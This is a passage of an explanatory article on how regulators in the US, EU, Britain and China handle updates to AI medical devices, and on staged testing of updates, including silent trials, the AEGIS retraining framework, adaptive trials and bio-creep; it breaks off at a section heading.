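The FDA describes three types of change that may be suitable to make without a new review. The first is better performance from retraining on the same kind of data. The second is a change in inputs, such as accepting scans from another manufacturer's machine or adding the patient's age. The third is a change in how the device is used, such as using it in a subgroup of the original patients for whom the manufacturer previously had too little data.

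The agency's hypothetical examples show how narrow the difference can be between a change that fits the plan and one that doesn't:

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new submission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity within the margin | A new claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software for doctors | Use on more smartphones that meet the camera specifications | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
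| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for certain patients at particular sites | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity and more types of X-ray machine | Detecting a collapsed lung as well |

A better model can still need a new review. In the monitor example, retraining produces a model that has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate but can also predict instability in advance. An early warning could be very useful, but the manufacturer's plan has no test for it. A doctor may also respond differently to a patient who might become unstable later than to one who already is.

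The ventilator example shows that a change listed in the plan can still require a new submission. The manufacturer had planned to retrain the model for these patients, but it couldn't use the reference standard in its protocol and substituted another. It needed a new submission because it had changed the test.

The law requires every change to stay within the device's intended use. The FDA generally also wants the device to keep the same indications for use, meaning the condition and patients it is for. It allows some exceptions, such as specifying that the device also works with another component. The FDA also considers the device's benefits and risks, so it might accept a change to one product and refuse the same change to another.

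### Automatic and site-specific updates

The FDA's guidance covers continuous learning, in which a device's software changes the model automatically, and the agency says it will consider plans for such devices. It suggests that manufacturers set guardrails on the range of automatic updates and discuss the plan with the agency before applying. For a recalibrated sepsis alert, the limit of −0.5 to 0.5 on the intercept would be one such guardrail.

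The guidance sets no limit on the size or frequency of automatic updates. It describes a range from annual or rarer updates, which leave a device mostly locked, to continuous change during use. The lack of a limit gives manufacturers flexibility but makes it hard to predict what the FDA will accept. A plan for automatic updates also needs a procedure that handles failed tests without waiting for someone to notice them.

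A manufacturer can propose different updates for different hospitals or patients. The plan has to explain which local conditions justify a separate version, and the labelling should describe the version each user has. Testing is harder because each version has to be tested on suitable cases. At the University of Michigan's sepsis rate of 41 per 1,000 patients, a test set with 100 sepsis cases would require about 2,400 patients, which could take a small hospital a long time to collect.

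### When an update fails or breaks the plan

If an update fails its test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the plan should require the manufacturer to record the result and not release the update. The manufacturer may test again if an investigation shows that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. Retesting is sensible if, for example, a computer fault corrupted the test files. But if a company keeps finding reasons to retest, a bad update is more likely to pass by luck, so the quality of the investigation matters.

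If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can seek to seize the product or obtain a court injunction. The manufacturer may skip a planned change, but changing the plan itself usually requires another submission.

Many devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older product has a change plan, the law requires the manufacturer to compare the new product with the version the FDA reviewed before any changes under that plan. Otherwise, a competitor could base its application on a version the agency had never examined. An updated version can become the basis for comparison once the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

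### One device and its plan

Contour ProtégéAI+ outlines organs on CT and MR scans so that staff planning radiotherapy can see which tissue to treat and which to protect. Its manufacturer, MIM Software, belongs to GE HealthCare. A medical professional has to review the outlines and correct them if necessary.

The FDA's clearance database shows whether each device has an authorised plan for updates. The entry for an earlier version of Contour ProtégéAI+, cleared in April 2023, shows no plan. The FDA cleared version 2.0 with a plan on 27 March 2026, 179 days after receiving the application, according to the 510k Database's *K253270 Contour ProtégéAI+*. Updates that follow the plan avoid this wait.

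The plan covers five kinds of change, according to the public summary the FDA (2026) released with its decision. MIM may add new models for CT or MR scans, and new models for cone-beam CT scans from three Elekta radiotherapy systems. It may retrain models using better data or network designs the FDA has already cleared. It may also apply its existing CT models to the Elekta scans after retesting them.

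Suppose MIM retrains its model of the male pelvis using better examples. It tests the outline of each organ in three ways:

1. **Distance between boundaries.** The average distance between the software's outline and the experts' outline must be below 3 mm, with an allowance for statistical uncertainty. It must also be non-inferior to the most recent release.
2. **Overlap.** The Dice score is twice the area or volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their sizes. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The new score must exceed a threshold based on the product's published past performance and be non-inferior to the most recent release.
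3. **User rating.** Users rate the outline from 1 (unusable) to 5 (usable as it is). The average must be at least 3, which means that it needs minor edits but still saves time.

Each organ must pass two of the three tests. MIM then checks whether the whole model increases the total length of outline that users would need to correct. Its staff compare the results with clinical guidelines and examine performance by age, sex, scanner, contrast dye and institution. If the update passes, MIM adds the test results to the user guide and contacts customers with release notes. Customers decide whether to install the update.

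When MIM adds an organ that no previous version could outline, it has no earlier results to compare with, so it uses Dice thresholds of 0.5 for small structures, 0.65 for medium ones and 0.8 for large ones.

An outline can pass the two-out-of-three rule even if users dislike it. In the tests for the 2026 clearance, users gave the outline of the optic chiasm, where the nerves from the eyes cross, an average rating of only 2.6. It still qualified because it passed the two geometric tests. It passed the overlap test narrowly. The lower confidence limit was 0.09 below the older comparison software, and the allowed margin was 0.1.

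But requiring an outline to pass all three tests could rule out a useful one. The software's outline of the left cochlea, a tiny structure in the inner ear, had a Dice score of 0.20, but users rated it 4.75 out of 5, and its boundary was on average 1.55 mm from the experts'. In such a small structure, a slight shift can remove most of the overlap and so lower the Dice score.

The FDA's guidance recommends testing an update against both the original device and the latest version, but the public summary of MIM's plan describes non-inferiority tests only against the latest version. The fixed 3 mm limit and the threshold based on past performance provide some protection against gradual decline across successive updates. Even so, the prostate outline in the 2026 tests was on average 1.52 mm from the experts' outline, so its average error could almost double before reaching 3 mm.

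The summary also doesn't give the margins for these future comparisons. The 2026 tests against the older software used margins of 0.1 for Dice and 2 mm for distance. If MIM used 2 mm again, a worsening prostate outline would breach the 3 mm limit before it failed the non-inferiority test.

This product suits a fairly broad plan because a professional checks each outline before anyone uses it for treatment. A sepsis alert has no equivalent check, because a patient it misses doesn't appear on the nurse's screen. The product's test data are also limited. All 189 images came from the United States, and those for the brain model came from a single institution, so the results are weak evidence of performance elsewhere.

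Some changes would still need a new submission. The intended use excludes finding or outlining lesions, and the plan allows retraining only on cleared network designs. MIM included its new design for the pelvis model, which uses three networks in sequence, in the 2026 application.

### Europe has two tests for the same update

The EU's AI Act also exempts some planned changes from a new review. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn after release, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. An AI medical device is generally high-risk under the Act if it needs assessment by a notified body.

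The article refers specifically to systems that continue to learn. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider planned in the initial assessment. A manufacturer that retrains a model by hand could therefore argue that its planned updates qualify too.

However, the device must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation. For the highest-risk devices, the manufacturer needs the notified body's approval for any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. The regulation as it came into force has no general exemption for changes planned in advance. Retraining usually aims to change performance, so an update that is exempt under the AI Act can still need approval under the Medical Device Regulation.

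In June 2025, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and AI Board issued joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, on how the two laws interact. They treat the laws as complementary and applicable at the same time, so a manufacturer must comply with both. The German notified bodies' demand for a defined version to test remains relevant because Article 43(4) allows for a system that keeps changing.

As adopted in 2024, the AI Act would apply its high-risk rules to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest. In December 2025, it proposed revising the device regulations to provide for predetermined change control plans and remove most of the AI Act's direct requirements for medical devices. Until the European Parliament and the Council adopt this revision and it takes effect, a manufacturer can write an American-style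 plan for Europe, but the notified body doesn't have to treat it as permission for later updates.

### Britain tested the idea in a workshop

British device regulations don't yet formally provide for change plans, although the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) supports them. On 11 February 2026, the agency held a workshop on the subject as part of AI Airlock, its programme for using real products to explore regulatory problems. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, published in June 2026, records the participants' views and is not official policy.

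The participants came from regulation, the National Health Service (NHS), industry, clinical practice and research. They first discussed a draft MHRA flowchart for deciding whether a change is significant. The flowchart covers the device's intended purpose, then changes to the product or model, and finally their effect and the regulatory response. The participants then applied these ideas to three products: a skin cancer triage tool, software that summarises patient records, and a tool that helps identify inherited eye diseases.

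The participants concluded that the size of a technical change is a poor guide to its importance. A small change to the display can move a decimal point or alter how doctors read a result. Retraining on more data from the same kinds of patients may matter much less. Reducing human oversight could matter even if the model's measured accuracy stays the same.

Intended purpose was the main boundary, but it is not always clear whether a change crosses it. For example, a manufacturer may say its device is for "all patients" and then start using it for a group that was barely represented in the training data. The participants disagreed about whether some such cases changed the intended purpose. They agreed that moving from adults to children would probably need a new assessment, as would any change that put the device in a higher risk class.

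They also agreed that several minor updates could together make a major change, and that a plan should track their combined effect. Nobody set a threshold for when that effect becomes significant, so a manufacturer must add up its changes without an agreed limit on the total.

#### What the three products showed

British datasets contain relatively few images of darker skin, so DeepX AI's skin cancer tool, Dermosight, could perform worse for patients with darker skin even if its average accuracy looked good. Participants supported the principle of planning in advance to retrain a model when monitoring finds such a gap. But the manufacturer might need images from other countries or synthetic images, and it isn't clear when the regulator would accept them. Synthetic images could also reproduce or increase the original bias.

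The record summariser, NHS Safe Summarisation, uses a large language model. Participants thought a plan could cover small changes to its instructions, if the manufacturer documented them and kept performance within set limits. They thought switching to another version of the underlying model was riskier and, in most cases, would probably fall outside a plan. They also questioned whether doctors would keep checking summaries carefully once they were used to them. A fall in review time could be a warning sign, though doctors might also get faster with practice.

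Eye2Gene, the eye disease tool, was still for research use. It combines retinal scans with genetic information, and its developers expect to add genes as knowledge grows. The test dataset will become less representative of what the tool does if it stays the same, but changing it along with the model would remove a fixed point of comparison. The participants saw a need to update such datasets but did not settle how regulators should treat the updates, or whether adding a gene changes the tool's intended purpose.

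Participants wanted plans to include conditions for returning to an earlier version or to working without AI, though a hospital may no longer have the staff or procedures it used before adopting the software. They also thought a manufacturer should not use a plan for changes it cannot monitor properly.

Participants agreed less about how much regulators should be involved. Some thought most changes should receive oversight, while others preferred a lighter process even for some significant changes. The workshop produced useful cases for future guidance and expert opinion on how plans should work. It did not measure how many bad updates the plans would stop, because no one retrained a product or put a faulty update through a plan.

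The delegates asked the MHRA for templates, worked examples, clearer rules on test datasets, and an explanation of when evidence from real use should override a planned update. They also wanted rules compatible with those of other countries, so manufacturers wouldn't have to prepare separate submissions for the same change.

### China uses a statistical test

China's rules allow some updates without a new review but do not allow a device to learn during clinical use. In its 2022 guidance, the Center for Medical Device Evaluation, which reviews applications for China's device regulator, requires manufacturers to turn off continuous learning or keep what the device learns out of clinical use. The Center explains that a hospital whose data and decisions retrain a device effectively becomes one of its developers, so it is unclear who is legally responsible for the result.

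For other updates, the rules distinguish between changes to the algorithm and changes that come only from more training data. A new model structure, a new type of input or retraining on an entirely new dataset usually counts as a major update. The manufacturer must apply to change the device's registration before releasing a major update.

If the manufacturer has only added training data, it compares the new version's performance with that of the last registered version, using the same test set and measures. If the difference is statistically significant, the update is major. Otherwise, it is minor and the manufacturer handles it through its own quality system. Because the baseline stays the same after minor updates, a series of small declines is less likely to escape review.

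The result depends heavily on the number of test cases. Suppose a test set contains 100 patients with sepsis. The registered alert catches 60 of them and the retrained alert catches 53. The retrained alert misses 14 patients whom the registered alert caught, and catches 7 whom the registered alert missed. An exact paired test gives a p-value of about 0.19, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The update would therefore count as minor on this measure, even though sensitivity fell by 7 percentage points.

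With 1,000 patients and the same proportions, the p-value is far below 0.001 and the update counts as major. The loss per 100 patients is the same, but the larger test can distinguish it from chance. A manufacturer with a small test set is therefore less likely to need a new review, which is the opposite of what a regulator would want.

The rule also applies to improvements. If the retrained alert caught 67 of every 100 patients, the larger test would make that update major too. Reviewers could then check whether the gain is real and whether the new version has other effects, but the review would delay a better model. A non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin would pass this improvement and fail the update tested on 100 patients.

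### What each system fixes in advance

| System | What is fixed before the update | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | The permitted changes, test methods and pass marks in an authorised plan | How broad a plan the FDA will accept for a particular device, and how far automatic updates may go |
| European Union | Changes recorded in the first assessment under the AI Act | Whether the notified body requires approval under device law |
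| Britain | No formal plan yet; workshop participants would exclude changes of purpose or increases in risk class | When a change is significant, and when several small changes need a new assessment |
| China | A ban on learning in clinical use, and a comparison with the last registered version | How large a change in performance the test set can detect |

A manufacturer might retrain a sepsis alert on more data without changing its inputs or purpose, raising its sensitivity from 60% to 66% without increasing false alarms. In the United States, the manufacturer could release the new version immediately if the FDA had authorised a plan for that change and the new version had passed every test. Without a plan, the manufacturer would probably need to make a new submission.

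In China, the same improvement would require a registration change if the test set was large enough to make it statistically significant. In the EU, planning the change in advance could satisfy the AI Act, but the notified body could still insist on reviewing the new performance. A British manufacturer would have to decide whether the update was significant under existing rules, which the MHRA acknowledges can require reassessment even for limited changes.

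If sensitivity instead fell from 60% to 57% in exchange for fewer false alarms, an American plan with a 5-point margin could allow the update, provided the test was large enough to rule out a loss of more than 5 points. China's rule could also allow it if the test was too small to detect the loss.

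## How is an update tested in stages before it reaches patients?

A manufacturer with an authorised change plan can release an update once it passes the plan's tests. Those tests may use only stored cases, so staged evaluation provides several more chances to catch a bad update before many patients depend on it.

Published sequences differ in detail. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, a guide to managing such products, starts with a log of what changed and tests before release. Local acceptance tests, a small first release, closer monitoring and full release follow, and the hospital sets the conditions for going back in advance. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, which covers drugs for an irregular heartbeat, also includes a randomised trial. A typical order for an update is:

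| Stage | Patients exposed | What it can reveal that the previous stage can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed held-out test set | None | Whether the update does worse than the old version on the same cases |
| Recent local data | None | Changes in the hospital's patients, equipment or records since someone collected the fixed set |
| Shadow deployment | None | Missing or late inputs, faulty data feeds, slow output and the number of alerts staff would receive |
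| Limited release under supervision | Those in a few wards or clinics | Whether staff understand the output, ignore it or trust it too much |
| Wider release | Most or all | Rare harms, differences between sites, and effects on patients' health |

The fixed set gives the cleanest comparison because both versions process the same cases, but it gradually stops resembling the hospital's current cases. Recent local data correct for that, but stored records also include results that arrived after the model would have run. A live sepsis alert can use only what is already in the record, so a model can pass both tests and still fail in shadow deployment.

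### A shadow deployment in Toronto

The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto found such a failure in 2020. Its model reads ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Some cases resolve without treatment, and the model predicts which will need surgery so that fewer children undergo invasive tests.

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe what happened when the model ran on new patients from August to December 2020. A separate research team recorded the predictions, and the doctors treating the children didn't see them. These are the results for the version that used only images:

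| Test | Kidneys | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random fifth of the original data | About 330 | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First shadow deployment | 523 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| The same 523 kidneys after a change to the image files | 523 | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Retrained model, second shadow deployment | 711 | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first shadow deployment, the model flagged every kidney as needing surgery. The researchers initially thought this happened because the patients were younger than those in the original data (35 weeks on average, compared with 61) and had more obstructed kidneys on the right side. But giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC to only 0.51.

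The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEG before the model read them restored most of its performance.

A larger held-out set would not have revealed this fault, because the set was a random fifth of the original data and had the same file format as the rest. The researchers needed a second shadow deployment because they had used the first group of patients to find the fault and retrain the model. Those patients could no longer provide an independent test.

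In the second shadow deployment, the final version caught about 74 of the 75 obstructed kidneys. It still flagged roughly 305 of the 636 that didn't need surgery, so only about one warning in five was correct.

### What a silent test of an update can miss

McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, use "silent trial" and "shadow evaluation" interchangeably, and see the lack of local evidence on performance and safety as a major gap. The method is spreading, and *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such tests in pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations in 16 countries. But Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that researchers run them in very different ways and lack clear guidelines. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that an update "passed a silent trial"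 unless the hospital also reports what it measured and for how long.

Testing an update silently is also harder than testing a hospital's first model, because staff still see the old version's alerts. An alert can help create the sepsis label used to judge it, so the old version may look better than it is. Early treatment can prevent the predicted outcome and make a correct warning look like a false alarm. In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) warn that a model retrained on such records may learn that high-risk patients are safe.

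The length of the shadow stage depends on how quickly outcomes arrive and how common they are. In the four systems studied in *Validation is not enough*, outcomes for acute care usually arrived within hours or days, while those for diagnosis and imaging took weeks. Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, spent six months silently running a model that predicts length of stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that this silent run covered 1,052 admissions.

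That would be far too few to detect a modest loss of sensitivity in a sepsis alert. Suppose the old and new versions are equally sensitive but give different results for 20% of patients with sepsis. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point loss, a hospital would need about 630 patients with sepsis. At the University of Michigan's rate of 41 per 1,000, it would need more than 15,000 hospital patients to find that many. A shorter shadow stage can still reveal a broken data feed, as in Toronto, but can't show that the new alert is non-inferior.

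### From a few clinicians to everyone

Software companies call a limited first release a "canary" release, and usually judge it on things like user engagement or system errors. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that this is difficult for a model that is responding to drift, because the patients may still be changing during the comparison and the drift may have damaged the new version. If a hospital compares sepsis deaths in the month before an update with those in the month after, a flu outbreak could easily hide the update's effect. It is better to run both versions over the same weeks with different wards or clinicians.

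Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested a new version of its AI Consult software in a similar way. AI Consult uses an OpenAI language model to check clinicians' notes for possible errors. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that the first version gave advice only when a clinician asked for it. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 cases and found no harmful advice, but clinicians used the software in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions.

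The second version checks every visit automatically and interrupts the clinician with a red warning if it finds a serious problem. Testing before release showed that dismissing one red warning could trigger another check and another warning. In trials with clinicians, this version also gave too many red warnings about incomplete patient histories, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those warnings.

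Penda then gave the new version to about half its clinicians and ran it in shadow mode for the rest. The test covered 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that saw the warnings. The effect grew once managers began encouraging clinicians to use the software. In the group that saw the warnings, the share of visits that started with a red warning fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid the errors, an effect that a silent test can't measure.

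The benefit to patients is less certain. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, and the difference could be due to chance. Several of the researchers also worked for Penda or OpenAI.

Few manufacturers publish evidence of this kind. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) describes a study of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices. The researchers could link only 2.5% of them to registered prospective trials, and only three had an evaluation of clinical effectiveness.

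A hospital needs to know when to withdraw a released version that gets worse. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes the procedure on PACS-AI, a platform for running imaging models in hospitals. A model that breaches a limit goes through silent testing again, and the hospital returns to an earlier version if the problem persists. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, also recommends suspending a system when its required inputs are unavailable. Both approaches require someone to define in advance, as a number, what counts as worse.

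### AEGIS: writing the decisions down

AEGIS, which Afdideh and colleagues at Karolinska Institutet in Sweden published in March 2026, turns these decisions into explicit rules. It retrains a model in rounds and uses three sets of data:

- The **training set** grows as new cases arrive.
- The **golden set** stays the same and never enters training, so every version faces the same test.
- The **drifting set** is the newest batch of cases. AEGIS uses it to look for changes in the patients and to check the model already in use, then adds it to the training set.

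For each new version, AEGIS works through four possible decisions in order and stops at the first that applies. In the sepsis test, the rules were:

1. **Reject** the version if its sensitivity is below 0.65.
2. Send it to **clinical review** if its sensitivity is below 0.66, if its specificity is below 0.60, or if its sensitivity is more than 0.015 below a fixed reference. The reference was 0.723, the sensitivity of the first approved version, so this last limit was 0.708.
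3. Give **conditional approval**, with closer monitoring, if between 30% and 70% of the monitored inputs have shifted, or if there is a concern about fairness or explainability.
4. **Approve** it otherwise.

A separate **alarm** covers the model already in use. It goes off if the model's sensitivity on the newest batch is below 0.65 or clearly below its result on the golden set, or if more than 90% of the monitored inputs have shifted. AEGIS can therefore approve a new version and raise an alarm about the old one in the same round.

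#### The sepsis test

The developers used public records of 20,336 intensive care patients from Hospital A and set aside 4,067 of them as the golden set. They ran 11 rounds, numbered 0 to 10. The drift score in the table is the share of monitored inputs that had shifted.

| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Drift score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | First training set | 0.723 | 0.933 | 0 | Approve |
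| 1–5 | Real patients from Hospital A | 0.742–0.753 | 0.926–0.932 | 0 | Approve |
| 6 | Real patients, half from Hospital B | 0.809 | 0.881 | 0.412 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | 3,000 records from Hospital A | 0.702 | 0.950 | 0 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 artificially distorted records | 0.697 | 0.956 | 1.000 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | 3,000 records from Hospital A | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.029 | Approve |
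| 10 | 25,000 deliberately corrupted records | 0.428 | 0.999 | 1.000 | Reject, with alarm |

Under the published rules, round 8 should have gone to clinical review. Its sensitivity was 0.026 below the reference, which exceeded both the 0.015 tolerance and the 0.021 drop that sent round 7 to review. The paper records round 8 as having passed every check and does not explain why. Either the software didn't apply the rule or the published rule is incomplete. Readers can easily find the discrepancy because the developers published both the limits and the results. They would have had much less to check if a committee had approved round 8 on general impressions.

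The rules also handle drift oddly. A moderate shift in the inputs leads to conditional approval, but a shift in every input only raises an alarm about the old version and does not hold back the new one. A drift score between 0.70 and 0.90 triggers neither response. Afdideh and colleagues argue that an alarm about the old model strengthens the case for releasing the new one. But the new version was approved on the golden set, which contains no patients like those in the distorted batch, so there is no evidence that it would perform any better on them.

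Another problem is the small number of sepsis patients. The developers consider 4,067 patients enough to compare raw scores without a range of uncertainty, but if sepsis was as common in the golden set as in the first training set (8.8%), only about 360 of them had sepsis and count towards sensitivity. The tolerance of 0.015 would then amount to five or six patients. Round 7 would have missed seven or eight more patients than the reference version, and round 8 about two more than round 7.

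Round 9 had the highest sensitivity and received full approval, but it would falsely flag 144 of every 1,000 patients without sepsis, compared with 67 for the first version. AEGIS compared sensitivity with the reference but required only that specificity stay above a minimum. The AUROC barely changed between rounds 0 and 9, which suggests that retraining mostly moved the alert threshold.

In this test, every batch joined the training set whatever AEGIS decided about the model. Rejecting round 10 kept a bad model out of use, but that round's corrupted records, which made up just over half the training set, would have stayed for the next retraining. In real use, AEGIS requires quality checks and expert review before data enter the system. The version already in use also set off the alarm, so the hospital would have had no safe model to return to, at least for patients like those in the corrupted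 batch.

The developers chose the later batches to trigger particular decisions, so the test shows that the rules can produce each decision, but not how often they would catch a real fault. The model also used data from each patient's whole stay in intensive care, while a real alert has to work before the stay ends. No clinicians used the model's predictions to treat patients or carried out the review that round 7 called for.

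#### The brain tumour test

In the second test, models outlined the core of brain tumours on MRI scans and were scored by the Dice measure of overlap. The golden set contained 200 patients scanned after treatment. A model trained on the other 1,150 such patients scored 0.726, which became the reference, and the developers set the floor 0.05 lower, at 0.676. They then started again with 200 training patients and added more in each round.

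AEGIS rejected the first two versions, which scored 0.646 and 0.673. Later versions improved, and the one from round 7 became the best release, with a score of 0.742. By then, the developers had begun adding scans taken before surgery, which was a real shift in the data because these scans don't show the cavity that surgery leaves.

As more of these scans entered training, the score on the golden set fell to 0.723 in round 8 and 0.698 in round 12. AEGIS rejected all five versions after round 7. They scored above the floor, but the rules for this test allowed no drop from the last release's score. Meanwhile, the score on the newest batch rose from 0.892 in round 7 to 0.931 in round 11.

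Whether these rejections were right depends on the hospital's patients. The round 7 model was probably the best choice for scans after treatment. A hospital that mostly scans patients before surgery might have been better off with the round 11 model, which the rules kept out of use. The scores on the newest batches aren't enough to decide this, because each batch contained different patients. The round 6 model had trained on no scans from before surgery and still scored 0.836 on its newest batch, so those scans may be easier to outline.

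Chance could also explain some of the decisions. Scores varied so much from patient to patient that the average over 200 patients had a standard error of about 0.02, roughly the gap between rounds 7 and 8. The alarm was even more sensitive, going off in round 3 because the score on the newest batch had fallen from 0.748 to 0.745.

AEGIS covers only some of the stages. Its tests on the golden and drifting sets correspond to the first two, and its alarm is useful after release. An approved sepsis alert would still need a shadow deployment to find a fault like the one in Toronto, and a limited release to show how nurses respond to it.

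### Trials that continue while the system changes

Staged testing depends on each version staying the same until its test ends. This is difficult for a randomised trial, which Fosset and colleagues say typically takes at least a year. By the end, the hospital may be using a different model. Medical standards can also change during a trial. For example, a new international definition of sepsis was published in 2016.

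*Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) proposes letting the system change during the trial. It calls the usual approach "linear" because developers train a model, freeze it and then deploy it. The proposed alternative is **dynamic deployment**, in which training, use and monitoring happen at the same time. The proposal is mainly about large language models.

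Suppose a hospital tests software that drafts doctors' notes. Some doctors use it and others write their notes as usual. The hospital tracks how long each note takes, how experts rate the drafts and how patients do afterwards. It uses these results to retrain the model, rewrite its instructions, redesign the screen or teach doctors to use the software better. It could also switch to another company's model. The trial keeps comparing the two groups of doctors throughout these changes, so it tests the whole system, including its users and the way it changes, rather than a particular set of parameters.

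Rosenthal and colleagues point to a precedent in early cancer trials, where researchers have used the continual reassessment method since 1990. They update a statistical model with each patient's response and use it to choose the next patient's treatment. The comparison is limited because the drug itself does not change during such a trial. At the end, the researchers can recommend a particular dose for a later trial to test, whereas a dynamic deployment may have no equivalent fixed result.

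#### Which version did the trial test?

The main objection is that such a trial measures the average effect of several versions, not the effect of any one. Suppose a sepsis alert goes through four versions in a year, each used for 3,000 patients and compared with 3,000 others receiving usual care. The first three versions prevent 12, 10 and 8 deaths per 1,000 patients, and the fourth causes 6 extra deaths per 1,000. On average, the alert prevents 6 deaths per 1,000. If about 5% of patients die, the uncertainty around that average is about 5.5 deaths per 1,000 either way, so the hospital would conclude that the alert saves lives. For the fourth version alone, the uncertainty is about 11 either way, too wide to reveal the harm, so the hospital would keep using a version that increases deaths.

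A supporter could reply that the trial measures the effect of adopting the alert together with its updating procedure, which is what a hospital gets. The iLet trial tested an insulin pump's learning rule this way, but 219 people used the pump, so the researchers saw the rule adapt 219 times. A hospital-wide system produces only one sequence of updates, and another hospital using the same procedure could end up with a very different model. The reply is also weaker if the procedure itself can change, for instance when the hospital switches to another company's model.

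Some researchers therefore want trials to keep the software version fixed. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* proposes a trial across several regions in which every site uses the same frozen version and threshold. Any local recalibration would count as a departure from the trial's plan. This would make it easier to tell whether results differ because of the region or the software, but the version may be out of date by the time the trial ends.

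Shanmugam, Rajendran and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* that retraining a model partway through a trial can also put patients at risk, so adaptive trials need closer ethical oversight. One safeguard is to admit a new version only after it has passed the earlier stages, including shadow deployment, and to record which version handled each patient. Waiting slows learning, but the records let researchers look for a sudden change after an update. Rosenthal and colleagues accept that continual learning may be too dangerous for some uses, such as surgical robots and systems with no human in the loop.

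Many trials don't even report which version of the AI they tested. The 2020 standard for reporting AI trials, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, requires researchers to name the version and say whether it changed during the trial. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* found that only 23.0% of articles on generative AI trials reported the version. Companies often update these models without announcing what changed, so some of these trials may have unintentionally tested a model that changed partway through.

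#### Reusing an earlier trial

Making each version's trial cheaper would reduce the need to let the system change during a trial. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called BRIDGE for models that select high-risk patients for treatment or further tests. Researchers run the new model on the records of patients from the old model's trial. If both models flag a patient, the treatment would have been the same, so the existing result can be reused. The new trial mainly has to recruit patients whom only the new model flags.

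For example, if a trial needs 1,000 high-risk patients and the old model would also have flagged 650 of them, researchers may need to recruit only 350. Nercessian and colleagues found about that much overlap between two sepsis models when they compared the highest 5% of risk scores. Overlap was 46.6% for two breast cancer models with the same prediction target but only 2.5% for two with different targets. In simulated breast screening trials, the design cut recruitment by 46.6% and saved more than $2.8 million.

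The savings depend on the two trials having similar patients, treatments and outcome definitions, and on doctors following both models' advice equally closely. A changing hospital may not meet these conditions. The main form of the design also measures the benefit only among patients whom the new model flags, so it leaves out a sepsis patient whom the old alert would have caught but the new one misses. Researchers testing an update would therefore also need to compare the two models directly.

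## Can a series of acceptable updates make a model worse?

Yes, each update can pass a non-inferiority test even as the small losses add up to a large one. This gradual decline is called bio-creep, a term from drug trials. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how a slightly inferior treatment passes its trial and then becomes the comparison for the next one.

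Suppose drug A prevents four migraine days a month. Regulators typically want a non-inferiority margin that preserves at least half of the older drug's effect, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*. Drug B can then prevent just over two days and count as non-inferior to A, and drug C can prevent just over one day and count as non-inferior to B. If each trial compares the new drug only with the previous one, nobody sees how little of the original benefit is left. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, recommends basing the margin partly on the older drug's placebo-controlled results.

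Medical devices carry the same risk. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found that comparisons between manufacturers' stents or valves often allowed relative margins above 1.5, equivalent to an increase of more than 50% in bad outcomes. Patients who don't stick to their assigned treatment add to the risk by making the two groups look more alike. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A live comparison of two sepsis alerts could lead to a similar error if nurses ignored both.

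### What counts as an acceptable update

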